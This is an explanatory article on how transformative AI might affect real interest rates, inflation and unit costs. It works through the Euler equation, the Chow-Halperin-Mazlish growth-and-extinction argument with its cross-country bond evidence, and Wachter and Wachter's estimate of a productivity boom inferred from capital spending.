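# Transformative AI, interest rates and prices: the investment boom and the fall in unit costs that may follow

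## What interest rates, unit costs and inflation have to do with AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may affect the economy in two phases. In the first, firms spend heavily on data centres, chips and power plants. Their competition for savings, workers and materials pushes up some prices and raises real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation). In the second, the new equipment lowers the cost of producing a unit of output in many industries, and prices rise more slowly or fall. In a March 2024 newspaper column, the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that real rates would rise for several decades, until AI had created enough new wealth to replenish savings. In *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) think inflation could also rise first and fall later.

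Economists disagree about both the investment boom's effect on interest rates and the fall in prices that may follow. Kevin Warsh, who leads the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), holds that AI's boost to supply justifies low interest rates, while several other Fed officials see clearer evidence of AI spending than of AI productivity, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, a Minneapolis Fed article (Horwich, 2026), describes the more conventional account, in which the demand that comes with growth outweighs cheaper production, so rates stay up and prices fall only in the far future, if at all. Two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca reach opposite results on rates. According to the newsletter publisher Blockworks, a race to own AI drives rates higher in one, while in the other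 the risk-free rate falls to near zero even as growth jumps from 2 to 11 percent a year.

### The real rate as a price

AI could raise or lower interest rates, because an interest rate is a price and AI can shift both the supply of savings and the demand for them. The real interest rate is what a lender gains in goods rather than in money. It settles where the amount people want to save equals the amount that firms, home-builders and governments want to invest. When the rate rises, people usually save more because they earn more by waiting to spend, and firms invest less because weaker projects become unprofitable.

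In a hypothetical economy with a real interest rate of 2 percent, savers put aside $1,000 billion a year and firms want to invest the same amount. Each percentage point added to the rate raises saving by $50 billion and cuts investment by $50 billion. Data centres then start to look profitable, and firms want to invest $200 billion more than before at any given rate. At 2 percent, they now want to invest $1,200 billion, but savers still put aside only $1,000 billion. Lenders can therefore charge more, and the rate rises to 4 percent, where saving and investment are equal again at $1,100 billion. New saving funds half of the boom. The other half is funded by money that would have gone to projects, such as houses, that were worthwhile at 2 percent but aren't at 4.

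Something like this displacement may be happening in the United States. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts capital expenditure by the five largest technology firms at $380 billion in 2025. Yet Horwich reports that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has shrunk. The Fed's efforts to reduce inflation also hold back house-building, so AI does not explain all of the decline in housing.

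A fall in saving also raises the interest rate. If the households in the example expect AI to make them richer, and so save $100 billion less at every rate, the rate rises from 4 to 5 percent. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Fed governor Barr (2026) expects both higher investment and lower saving to push rates up if AI brings a lasting gain in productivity, because firms need more capital to exploit the technology and households save less when they foresee higher lifetime earnings. If households instead fear for their jobs and save $200 billion more, which economists call precautionary saving, the rate stays at 2 percent even with the whole data-centre boom. Supply and demand analysis gives the direction of each effect, but its size has to be estimated from evidence.

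Loan contracts name a nominal rate, in money terms. The Fisher relation connects it to the real one:

nominal rate = real rate + expected inflation

A lender who charges 5 percent for a year and expects prices to rise by 3 percent expects a real return of about 2 percent. Subtracting inflation from the interest rate is an approximation that works well at low rates. In this case, a $100 loan comes back as $105 and goods that cost $100 now cost $103, so the lender can buy 1.9 percent more. Real rates and expected inflation can move in opposite directions, which matters to anyone looking for signs of AI in bond yields. The yield on an ordinary bond, its annual return if the buyer holds it to maturity, can fall because investors expect less inflation, even while the real rate rises. Inflation-linked bonds such as the US government's TIPS avoid this problem because their yields are already real.

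### The natural rate and the central bank

Central banks set a short-term nominal interest rate. Whether that rate is tight or loose depends on a benchmark called the natural rate, or r*, which is the real short-term rate at which the economy runs at capacity with stable inflation. *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* (Lenzu, 2026) describes r* as the rate that equates desired saving and investment when output is at its potential. It is the balancing price in the invented economy, with the added condition that there is neither a slump nor overheating.

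If the central bank holds the real rate below r*, borrowing is cheap relative to what projects earn. Households and firms then try to buy more than the economy can produce, employers run short of workers and parts, and inflation rises. If it holds the rate above r*, spending falls short of what the economy can produce, unemployment rises and inflation falls. Paulson (2026), president of the Philadelphia Fed, would set the rate above r* when growth threatens to cause inflation and below it when a drop in demand threatens jobs.

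The trouble is that nobody can observe r*. Economists often summarise a central bank's behaviour by a rule of roughly this form:

i = r* + π + a(π − π*) + bx

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, x is output relative to capacity, and a and b are positive weights. Lenzu points out that reacting to inflation and activity is not enough, because r* enters the rule directly. If AI raises r* by one percentage point and the central bank keeps its old estimate, it will set its rate one point too low at every level of inflation and output, making policy unintentionally loose. Policy will be too tight if AI lowers r* and the central bank doesn't notice.

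Paulson gives an idea of how far American policymakers think the benchmark might move. In nominal terms, the long-run Fed rate would be about 2.5 percent if productivity growth slips back to the 1 to 1.5 percent a year of the 2010s, about 3.1 percent if AI brings a surge of several years and growth then settles near 2.25 percent, and 3.5 percent if AI permanently lifts growth noticeably above that. Subtracting the Fed's 2 percent inflation target gives natural rates of 0.5, 1.1 and 1.5 percent, so the natural rate would be one percentage point higher if AI is a lasting success than if it disappoints.

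### Unit costs and prices

The second phase works through unit cost, which is the cost of the labour, capital and materials needed to produce one unit of output. The labour part is the hourly wage divided by output per hour. A worker who earns $30 an hour and makes 10 units an hour costs the firm $3.00 a unit. If the wage rises by 4 percent, to $31.20, and output per hour rises by 6 percent, to 10.6 units, the labour cost falls to $2.94 a unit. That is a drop of about 2 percent, roughly the difference between the two growth rates. The worker earns more and the product costs less to make. If the wage had also risen by 6 percent, the worker would have received the whole gain and unit labour cost would have stayed at $3.00.

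Higher prices for other inputs can cancel out the saving on labour. Suppose each unit also needs $2.00 of electricity, equipment and materials, for a total of $5.00, and the data-centre boom raises the price of those inputs by 4 percent, to $2.08. Even though labour has fallen from $3.00 to $2.94, the total rises to $5.02. According to Lenzu, AI holds inflation down at business-cycle horizons only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the cost of inputs. It may not raise productivity at first. Firms use resources to retrain staff and rebuild their processes before they see the extra output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve.

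Wages also respond to productivity growth. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, distinguishes short-lived gains from persistent ones. If productivity growth rises only briefly, the reduction in costs tends to be the larger effect, and inflation falls. If the rise persists, people expect higher incomes for years ahead and start spending, firms compete for workers, and higher wages can outweigh the reduction in costs.

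Even a clear fall in one product's cost does not necessarily lower inflation. A relative price is the price of one thing measured against others. The general price level is the average money price of everything people buy, and inflation is the rate at which that average rises. Horwich notes that in June 2026 Apple announced a 25 percent price increase for the iPad Air and blamed the cost of memory and storage, for which data centres are competing. If a product that makes up 1 percent of household spending goes up by 25 percent and nothing else changes, the result is a one-time rise of a quarter of a percent in the price level. Central banks usually ignore such one-time increases. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that price increases caused by AI could be more persistent, because data-centre construction may go on for years.

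If AI halves the cost of software relative to haircuts, software could halve in price while haircuts stay the same, or software could stay the same while haircuts double. Technology determines the ratio of the two prices, but which outcome occurs depends on total spending, which the central bank has a good deal of influence over. Economists call a fall in the general price level deflation, and they call a slowdown in its rise disinflation.

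### How much growth counts as transformative

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on consequences, a system that could do little except speed up one important branch of science might qualify. One of his more concrete tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the work that accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016.

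Economists have not agreed on how fast growth must be for AI to count as transformative. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, mention a threshold of 30 percent annual growth in output, about ten times the average of the industrial age. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a later version of their agenda instead requires growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) of three to five times its historical average. Based on the post-war American average of about 2 percent, that would mean 6 to 10 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider full automation, in which machines outperform people at every economically valuable task. Growth could then approach 20 to 30 percent a year, the historical growth rate of computing power, because an economy can accumulate computers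 per person but not brains.

In the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Most economists expect much slower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 69 economists about a world in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. Their median forecast was growth of 3.5 percent, and their 80 percent range for 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. They cited slow adoption, scarce energy and chips, and an ageing population as limits on growth.

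An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years. At 15 percent it doubles in five years, and at 30 percent in less than three. Much of the disagreement over interest rates starts with how much growth people mean by "transformative". Models of transformative AI often assume growth of 10 to 30 percent a year, while Paulson uses the word for any productivity growth that stays above 2.25 percent.

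### Where the views part

Economists who agree on the growth rate may still disagree about who saves. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real rates should be high if transformative AI is near, whether people expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill them, since either prospect weakens the reason to save. This assumes that savers act on such forecasts. McKay doubts that many households connect a richer economy with their own future income, and Horwich finds no sign of precautionary saving either, with the US saving rate near historic lows. Households do seem to respond to the stock market. McKay estimates that they spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, and the richest tenth own almost 90 percent of the shares.

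Who owns the capital therefore matters. Korinek and colleagues reason that in the long run firms can build more machines, so competition brings the return on capital back to normal and the gains go to wages. Over a few years, however, capital is scarce and its owners receive the gains. In their extreme scenario, labour's share of income drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, likewise find that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically and lower labour's share. If the income goes to wealthy people who save most of it, savings grow and the natural rate of interest can fall. Musalem concedes this possibility but expects persistent gains to raise the rate.

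People also disagree about timing. When households expect productivity gains from AI, they spend more before output rises, which pushes up inflation. Musalem compares the promise of AI to a "news shock", meaning information about future productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues note that when the gains exceed expectations, the inflationary effect is weaker and may even reverse.

The last disagreement is over what the central bank should target. A central bank that targets 2 percent inflation has to keep total spending growing fast enough to offset falling unit costs, while one that targets total spending would let prices fall as output grows. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote *AGI and the EMH*, discussed the possible failings of inflation targeting when productivity grows rapidly in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

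## The view that expected growth or extinction raises long-term interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either rapid growth or extinction would raise long-term real interest rates, possibly years before AI changes what the economy produces. They consider an "aligned" case, in which AI serves human values and world GDP grows by more than 30 percent a year, and an "unaligned" case, in which AI causes human extinction.

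They first made the argument in January 2023, in the post *AGI and the EMH*. The draft paper followed that November and also covered shares, land and commodities. Halperin (2024) included it as a chapter of an MIT doctoral thesis. By December 2024 they had narrowed the title to real interest rates, as the abstract in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025) shows. The latest version dates from June 2026, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025) summarise it in a July 2026 revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The June version keeps the same two channels, but its appendix now contains several models that the 2023 draft discussed in its main text, in which faster growth leaves rates flat or lower.

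### Deriving the formula

Suppose a saver gives up one unit of consumption today and buys a bond that pays e^r units in a year, where r is the real interest rate with continuous compounding. The cost is today's marginal utility, meaning the satisfaction that one more unit would have brought. The gain is e^r units, each worth next year's marginal utility, after two deductions. People are impatient, which multiplies the gain by e^(−ρ). They may also not be there to enjoy it. If the chance of surviving the year is e^(−p), then p is roughly the yearly risk of extinction, as long as that risk is small. The saver is content to hold the bond when cost and gain are equal:

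u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) · e^(−p) · e^r · E[u′(C₁)]

Here C₀ is consumption this year, C₁ is consumption next year, u′ is marginal utility and E is the average over possible outcomes. If the right-hand side were larger, everybody would want to lend and the rate would fall until the two sides were equal. If it were smaller, everybody would want to borrow and the rate would rise. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

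The next step is to say how fast marginal utility falls as people get richer. The usual assumption is u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another unit. When γ is 2, doubling it cuts that value to a quarter. Writing x for the growth of consumption in logarithms, ln(C₁/C₀), and dividing both sides by u′(C₀) gives:

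1 = e^(r − ρ − p) · E[e^(−γx)]

Finally, suppose that x follows a bell curve with mean g and variance σ². The average of e^(−γx) is then e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²), a standard property of the normal distribution. Taking logarithms and rearranging leaves:

r = ρ + p + γg − ½γ²σ²

Chow and colleagues write the same relationship, but they include extinction risk in the impatience term and use the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (the inverse of γ) instead of γ.

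An expected boom raises r through γg, because the bond pays out when people already have plenty, and the risk of extinction raises r through p, because nobody may be left to collect. Uncertainty about growth lowers r, because extra consumption is worth most when people are poor, and a wider spread of outcomes therefore makes a safe bond more attractive. This effect is small in ordinary times. If yearly consumption growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and γ is 1, uncertainty takes 0.02 points off the rate. If AI raised the standard deviation to 20 points, uncertainty would take off 2 points, or 8 points if γ were 2.

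This derivation treats the whole economy as a single saver. Chow and colleagues also consider models in which people can't insure against losing their own income, and models with overlapping generations. In the simplest version with uninsured income, people save more as a precaution, which lowers the interest rate at every growth rate, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the interest rate by γ points. This result no longer holds exactly when the incomes of the keenest savers rise and fall more, or less, than everyone else's, and it can reverse if the people who hold bonds miss out on AI's gains altogether.

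### A worked example

If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is certain to be 2 percent and there is no risk of extinction, the one-year real rate is 1 + 2 = 3 percent.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that growth next year will be 30 percent, and an 80 percent chance that it will be 2 percent as before. (These are logarithmic rates, so 30 percent means consumption ends the year 35 percent higher.) Average growth is 7.6 percent, which suggests a rate of 8.6 percent, but savers care about average marginal utility, which gives a slightly lower rate. A unit next year is worth e^(−0.02), or 0.980 of a unit today, if growth is 2 percent, and 0.741 if growth is 30 percent. The weighted average is 0.932, whose logarithm is −7.0 percent. Adding 1 percent for impatience gives a rate of about 8.0 percent, which is 0.6 points lower than 8.6 percent because growth is uncertain.

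If the 20 percent chance were of extinction instead, next year's unit would be worth 0.980 with 80 percent probability and nothing otherwise. The average falls to 0.784 and the rate rises to 25.3 percent. Extinction has a much larger effect than an equally likely boom because even a 30 percent boom leaves the bond's payment with three-quarters of its value. Andrews and Farboodi point out that a world of unlimited abundance could also make the payment worthless. An investor could not tell from the bond's price alone whether the market expected that abundance or extinction.

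Chow and colleagues calculate that if 30 percent growth were certain, the interest rate would be 31 percent, again with γ at 1. They note that economists usually set the elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which puts γ between 0.5 and 5. Over that range, the same boom implies a rate from 16 to 151 percent, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

The effect on a longer bond depends on when savers expect the change, because a long yield is roughly the average of the one-year rates over the bond's life. If everyone expects growth of 2 percent for 20 years and 30 percent for the ten years after that, the 10-year and 20-year rates stay at 3 percent while the 30-year rate is about 12.3 percent. In *Basil Halperin*, an interview by Benzell and Fradkin, Halperin says he would therefore look at real rates at several maturities, not just the 30-year rate.

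Share prices are a less clear signal than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless. A boom would raise future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and if γ is above 1, the higher rate would lower share prices by more than the higher profits would raise them. Chow and colleagues add that the firm that builds transformative AI might be privately held, might have promised to give its profits away, or might lose them to a government that nationalises it.

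### Extinction and lesser disasters

The extinction channel raises interest rates only if the disaster kills everyone. In the earlier example of the 3 percent economy, a 5 percent chance of extinction would push the real rate up to 8.1 percent. A 5 percent chance that consumption halves next year would instead lower it to about −2.1 percent, because a unit of consumption would be worth twice as much as today in the bad outcome and people would badly want safe assets. An AI catastrophe that impoverishes people but leaves them alive therefore lowers the rate on safe bonds, provided that governments keep paying their debts. Economists study events of this kind, such as wars and depressions, as "rare disasters". Investors who fear AI without knowing which sort of disaster to expect could push rates either way.

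Nobody can observe how people save before an extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed. Baranov and Kohler studied the arrival of AIDS treatment in Malawi, which reached some places before others, and found that people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. Also in Malawi, Ciancio and colleagues gave the real odds to people who had underestimated their chances of survival, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

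These findings support the argument's first step, that people save less when they expect shorter lives. They cannot show that an economy-wide interest rate would move, and most of them concern schooling or livestock, not bonds. They may also understate the effect of expected extinction, because people who expect only their own early death may still save for their children, whereas extinction would kill the heirs too. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the argument assumes people don't save to leave bequests, but that assumption matters much less if nobody is left to inherit.

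The closest thing to a shared risk of death is the fear of nuclear war, and the evidence on it is confusing. According to the 2023 draft, a 1990 survey of 431 Americans found that those who thought nuclear war more likely saved more, and private saving in the United States rose and fell with public fear during the Cold War. The theory predicts the opposite. Only a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s fits the theory. An earlier post by the same authors interpreted the Cold War evidence in the opposite way, so one of the two accounts must be wrong, and the argument should not rely on either.

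### The cross-country test

If the formula describes real economies, countries should have higher real rates when people expect faster growth. To test this, Chow and colleagues collected yields on inflation-linked government bonds from 14 countries, mostly with ten-year maturities. The British data begin in 1985 and the American data in 1999. They also built a much larger sample by taking the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracting the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. The inflation and growth forecasts come from the survey firm Consensus Economics and cover 89 countries.

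Many of these governments might default, so their yields include compensation for that risk and are not risk-free rates. The authors therefore estimated default risk from the prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's failure to pay, and subtracted it from the yields. They had swap prices for 62 countries and assumed that lenders would recover 60 percent of their money after a default. They also dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point, or the real rate by more than three points, from one survey to the next.

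The table gives the percentage-point change in the ten-year real rate associated with a one-point rise in expected growth (γ in the formula).

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds less expected inflation, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
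| Change from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Change over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Change over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All sixteen estimates are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5 percent level (the exception, 0.28, is significant at 10 percent). The authors trust the changes more than the levels, because they cannot measure the level of a country's risk-free rate precisely. The twelve estimates based on changes average 0.53. If γ is 0.53 in the worked example, the 20 percent chance of a boom raises the one-year rate by 2.8 points, from 2.1 to 4.9 percent, compared with 5 points when γ is 1.

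Expected growth and real rates are linked, but only weakly. Changes in expected growth account for between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates, so other factors explain most of it. The paper responds that growth of 30 percent would be large enough to outweigh those factors. That may be true, but the data contain nothing close to such growth. Applying the estimates to transformative AI means extrapolating from shifts of less than half a percentage point between surveys to a shift of nearly 30 points.

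The abstract of the 2023 draft states that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, but the section that was to test this was marked as in progress. The test would have used announcements of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates. A commodity boom, for example, could lift both a country's growth forecasts and its interest rates, so it is safer to call the result a positive correlation, as Andrews and Farboodi do for the 2026 version.

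Chow and colleagues also compared real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, and they conclude that people's expectations were rational. But two 20-year periods that start a year apart share 19 years, so these charts contain far fewer independent observations than data points. Two of them, Halperin and Mazlish, have since complicated the conclusion. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (2025), they used the same survey and found that forecasters overreact when they look two or more years ahead. The overreaction in forecasts for years six to ten is more than double that in five-year forecasts. If bond investors overreact less than the forecasters, survey expectations swing too widely and the estimates of γ are too low. If investors overreact in the same way, the estimates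 are sound but interest rates contain the same mistakes as the forecasts.

### Why earlier studies found a weak or negative link

Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier papers that found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Those papers used short-term rates, different measures of expected inflation, or both.

Short-term rates make this view hard to test because growth and interest rates affect each other. A central bank that raises its rate to fight inflation slows spending, so for a year or two high real rates go with low growth. Once prices and wages have adjusted, faster growth raises the real rate. A study that mixes the two horizons can find a weak or negative link between growth and real rates even if the long-run theory is correct.

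Expected inflation is just as hard to measure. Most bonds in history promised payments that weren't adjusted for inflation, so researchers had to guess what inflation lenders expected, often by projecting past inflation forward. Chow and colleagues give an example from September 2023, when American inflation was falling quickly. Projecting the past year's inflation gave 3.7 percent for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent. An error of one percentage point in the real rate is large compared with the effects these studies look for. Real rates estimated from old bonds can also reflect the risk of default, which is probably why the estimates jump during the Napoleonic wars.

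Borio, Disyatat and colleagues (2019) pose a harder challenge in *Why so low for so long?*. Using data for 19 countries since 1870, they found that the usual explanations of real rates, based on saving and investment, fit some periods, particularly the last 30 years, but fail over the full sample. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided with changes in monetary regime, such as a move to a new system for controlling money. Chow and colleagues draw their data from almost exactly those 30 years, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The link may disappear in the older data because of bad measurement, or it may be a feature of recent decades. Inflation-linked bonds have not existed for long enough to settle the question.

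### What a richer future would buy

The growth half of the argument assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth less to people who are already rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth brings new things to buy as well as more of the old ones. If a $100,000 treatment will add ten healthy years to a person's life in 2045, someone who expects to be well off by then may still save hard for it. Money would then be worth more in the future than it is now, and Decker concludes that falling interest rates and heavy saving could be signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, is coming.

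Chow and colleagues accept that expected growth may not raise interest rates. They cite a model by Philip Trammell in which a stream of new goods keeps marginal utility high however much consumption grows. The term γg then vanishes, and expected growth has no effect on the rate. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with the average, since a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves nobody feeling richer. Neither exception affects the argument that expected extinction raises rates.

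A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* notes that the authors added the caveat about new goods after their original post, and thinks that it weakens the case without refuting it. The commenter argues that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility but not reversed it, and that most investors who expected AI to greatly increase their own consumption would expect the same again. The cross-country estimates fit this view, because new goods kept arriving throughout the decades covered by the data and the estimated γ is still positive, though only about half as large as in the worked example. However, AI might bring new goods faster than they arrived in those decades, and a much longer life is the obvious candidate for one that people would save for at any level of wealth.

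### Whose expectations set the rate

Alisdair McKay accepts the theory but doubts that ordinary savers behave as it requires, because he doubts that households connect a richer economy with their own future income. Chow and colleagues reply that long-term rates can rise even if households are completely short-sighted, as long as investors in financial markets are not. An investor who expects one-year rates of 31 percent in the 2040s will not hold a 30-year bond that yields 3 percent, and selling it pushes the long rate up today. This argument works less well for extinction than for a boom. High rates do eventually arrive in a boom and reward the investor who foresaw them, but an investor who foresees extinction can profit only if other people grow frightened before it happens.

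The argument also depends on how many investors must be convinced before rates move. Halperin first told Benzell and Fradkin that prices reflect the beliefs of the marginal trader, who probably has the best information. When pressed, he described asset prices as something like an average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by tolerance for risk. Rates would react much more slowly under the second account. If people who own 5 percent of the world's wealth expect growth of 30 percent and everyone else expects 2 percent, the average expectation is only 3.4 percent.

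Fradkin found it implausible that savers would be so confident about either utopia or extinction. He thought that uncertain people would save more as a precaution, and that a few owners might receive most of the gains. Benzell had once worried about cases in which AI takes over 60 percent of jobs and interest rates stay low anyway. Halperin answered that the paper deals only with the extreme scenario, which many people in the field were predicting when he and his co-authors wrote it. He similarly told the Mercatus Center that growth of 10 percent or more would certainly show up in interest rates, but that 5 percent, though astounding by historical standards, would be hard to detect. Limiting the claim to extreme cases makes it easier to defend, but the theory then offers few predictions about the milder outcomes that most economists expect.

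### Whether doomed people would spend

Some critics doubt that people who foresee extinction would borrow and spend. The forecast might be wrong, and anyone who had borrowed heavily because of it would then be ruined. A sensible saver might plan for the future in which humanity survives, because the plan only matters in that case, just as a losing card player plays as if the right card will still come.

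The comparison fails because the card player gains nothing from losing one way rather than another, whereas money spent today brings enjoyment whether or not the world ends. A saver who ignores the risk of extinction gives up certain consumption now for consumption that may never come. The formula requires only that a person who sees a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction want about 2 percentage points more interest before lending. That person can keep repaying debts and paying into a pension, and need not go on a spending spree. It is unclear how many people would adjust even that much. The studies from Malawi suggest that people respond to their own odds of survival, but the people studied had been given a treatment or a corrected estimate, and people facing the risk from AI have neither.

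The arguments above concern the supply of savings. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that demand for savings is probably raising interest rates already, through borrowing by firms such as Meta, which had just sold about $27 billion of bonds.

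## The view that demand for AI capital raises interest rates

Firms compete for funds when they expect new capital to earn a lot. A firm that expects a data centre to return 12 percent a year, after running costs and wear, gains by borrowing at any rate below 12 percent. If many firms have such projects, they bid up the real interest rate, even if households haven't thought about AI. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, argues that the cost of capital might have to rise along with the returns on new investment even if AI slows inflation.

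The largest American technology firms used to pay for their equipment out of profits. In the third quarter of 2025, they spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time, according to the New York Fed's *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). Firms that spend more than they earn need outside funding. But spending profits on data centres also uses up savings, because shareholders could otherwise have lent that money to others, so AI investment can push up interest rates even before firms start borrowing.

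Cowen made the argument early, in the March 2024 column where he predicted several decades of higher real rates. AI requires chips and the power to run them, and faster science makes further projects worth building. If AI made desalination affordable, for instance, developers would build more in the dry parts of California, Arizona and Nevada. He thought it plausible that AGI could raise American investment by 5 percent of GDP or more within a fairly short time, while ageing societies were running down their savings.

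Eight months earlier, in Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), he had been less convinced. He wrote that the owners of capital capture little of the gain from truly fundamental innovations, and that real returns seemed to have been falling for centuries. The first doubt still matters, because if competition passes AI's benefits on to customers, the data centres may earn only an ordinary return, and their owners will have no reason to outbid other borrowers. By 2026, though, the demand argument had become common in finance. Reuters reported that the Institute of International Finance and Barclays both argued that AI investment would raise the natural rate.

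### Inferring a productivity boom from capital spending

Cowen called his forecast a guess. Wachter and Wachter try to estimate the size of the boom from firms' spending. They reason that a firm buys equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. If AI becomes twice as productive, each machine earns more, and firms have to double their stock of machines to bring the return back down to that level. How much more productive firms believe AI has become can therefore be inferred from the growth in the stock they want. The calculation works without knowing the required return, as long as it hasn't changed.

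Their model has two sectors, AI and everything else. Productivity in the AI sector is flat in most years but occasionally jumps. They call such a jump a rare boom, by analogy with rare disasters. Earlier disaster models assumed that a shock reduces machines and productivity in the same proportion, so firms have no reason to change their investment. A boom instead leaves firms with far fewer machines than they want, so they rush to invest.

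In 2022, before the boom, the five largest firms invested $155 billion. AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so that spending would just maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the same firms are on course to spend $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter's formula gives the larger stock that would use up exactly this sum if firms expanded at once and then kept the equipment in repair. It comes to about $1,667 billion, or 2.69 times the old stock (figures in billions of dollars):

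155 for wear on the old stock + 1,047 for expansion + 3 × 417 for three years' wear on the new stock ≈ 2,452

Since the desired stock grows in step with productivity, AI-sector productivity must have risen about 2.7-fold for the spending to make sense.

Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion consists of forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027, and none of the firms has given formal guidance for 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, the factor would be 2.4. A bigger worry is that the method measures managers' beliefs, which can be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Firms may also overbuild because each hopes to win most of the market. Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm as if it alone would survive, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the worry about overbuilding, because under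 this method a firm that spends heavily in the hope of taking its rivals' customers will look as though its technology had improved.

They then suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not estimate it from data.

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output | GDP added by AI | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
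|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The AI sector starts at about 3 percent of output, so a 2.7-fold jump adds only 5 percent to GDP. Each later boom adds more because the sector is larger. The last column matters most for interest rates. In the moderate scenario, once firms have caught up, they need only replace worn-out equipment, so AI investment falls by 60 percent from its estimated 2027 level of $1,090 billion. Demand for funds will stay near the 2027 level or rise above it only if further booms arrive.

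Wachter and Wachter estimate from share prices that the chance of a boom after 2030 is 4 percent a year. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1 percent of the share price. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year in the long run. A 4 percent yearly chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces average growth of 6.8 percent.

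The economy as a whole approaches 7 percent growth only as AI comes to dominate it. In the moderate scenario, AI adds about 30 percent to GDP by 2050 on average, and no boom arrives between 2030 and 2050 in 44 percent of simulated paths. The long-run figure also reflects any mistakes investors are making, so if they are paying too much for shares, it overstates growth.

### Why the safe rate rises by only half a point

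Steady growth of 7 percent would add several percentage points to the real rate under the formula Chow and colleagues use. But Wachter and Wachter find that the risk-free rate rises only from 3.63 to 4.16 percent, because the growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps.

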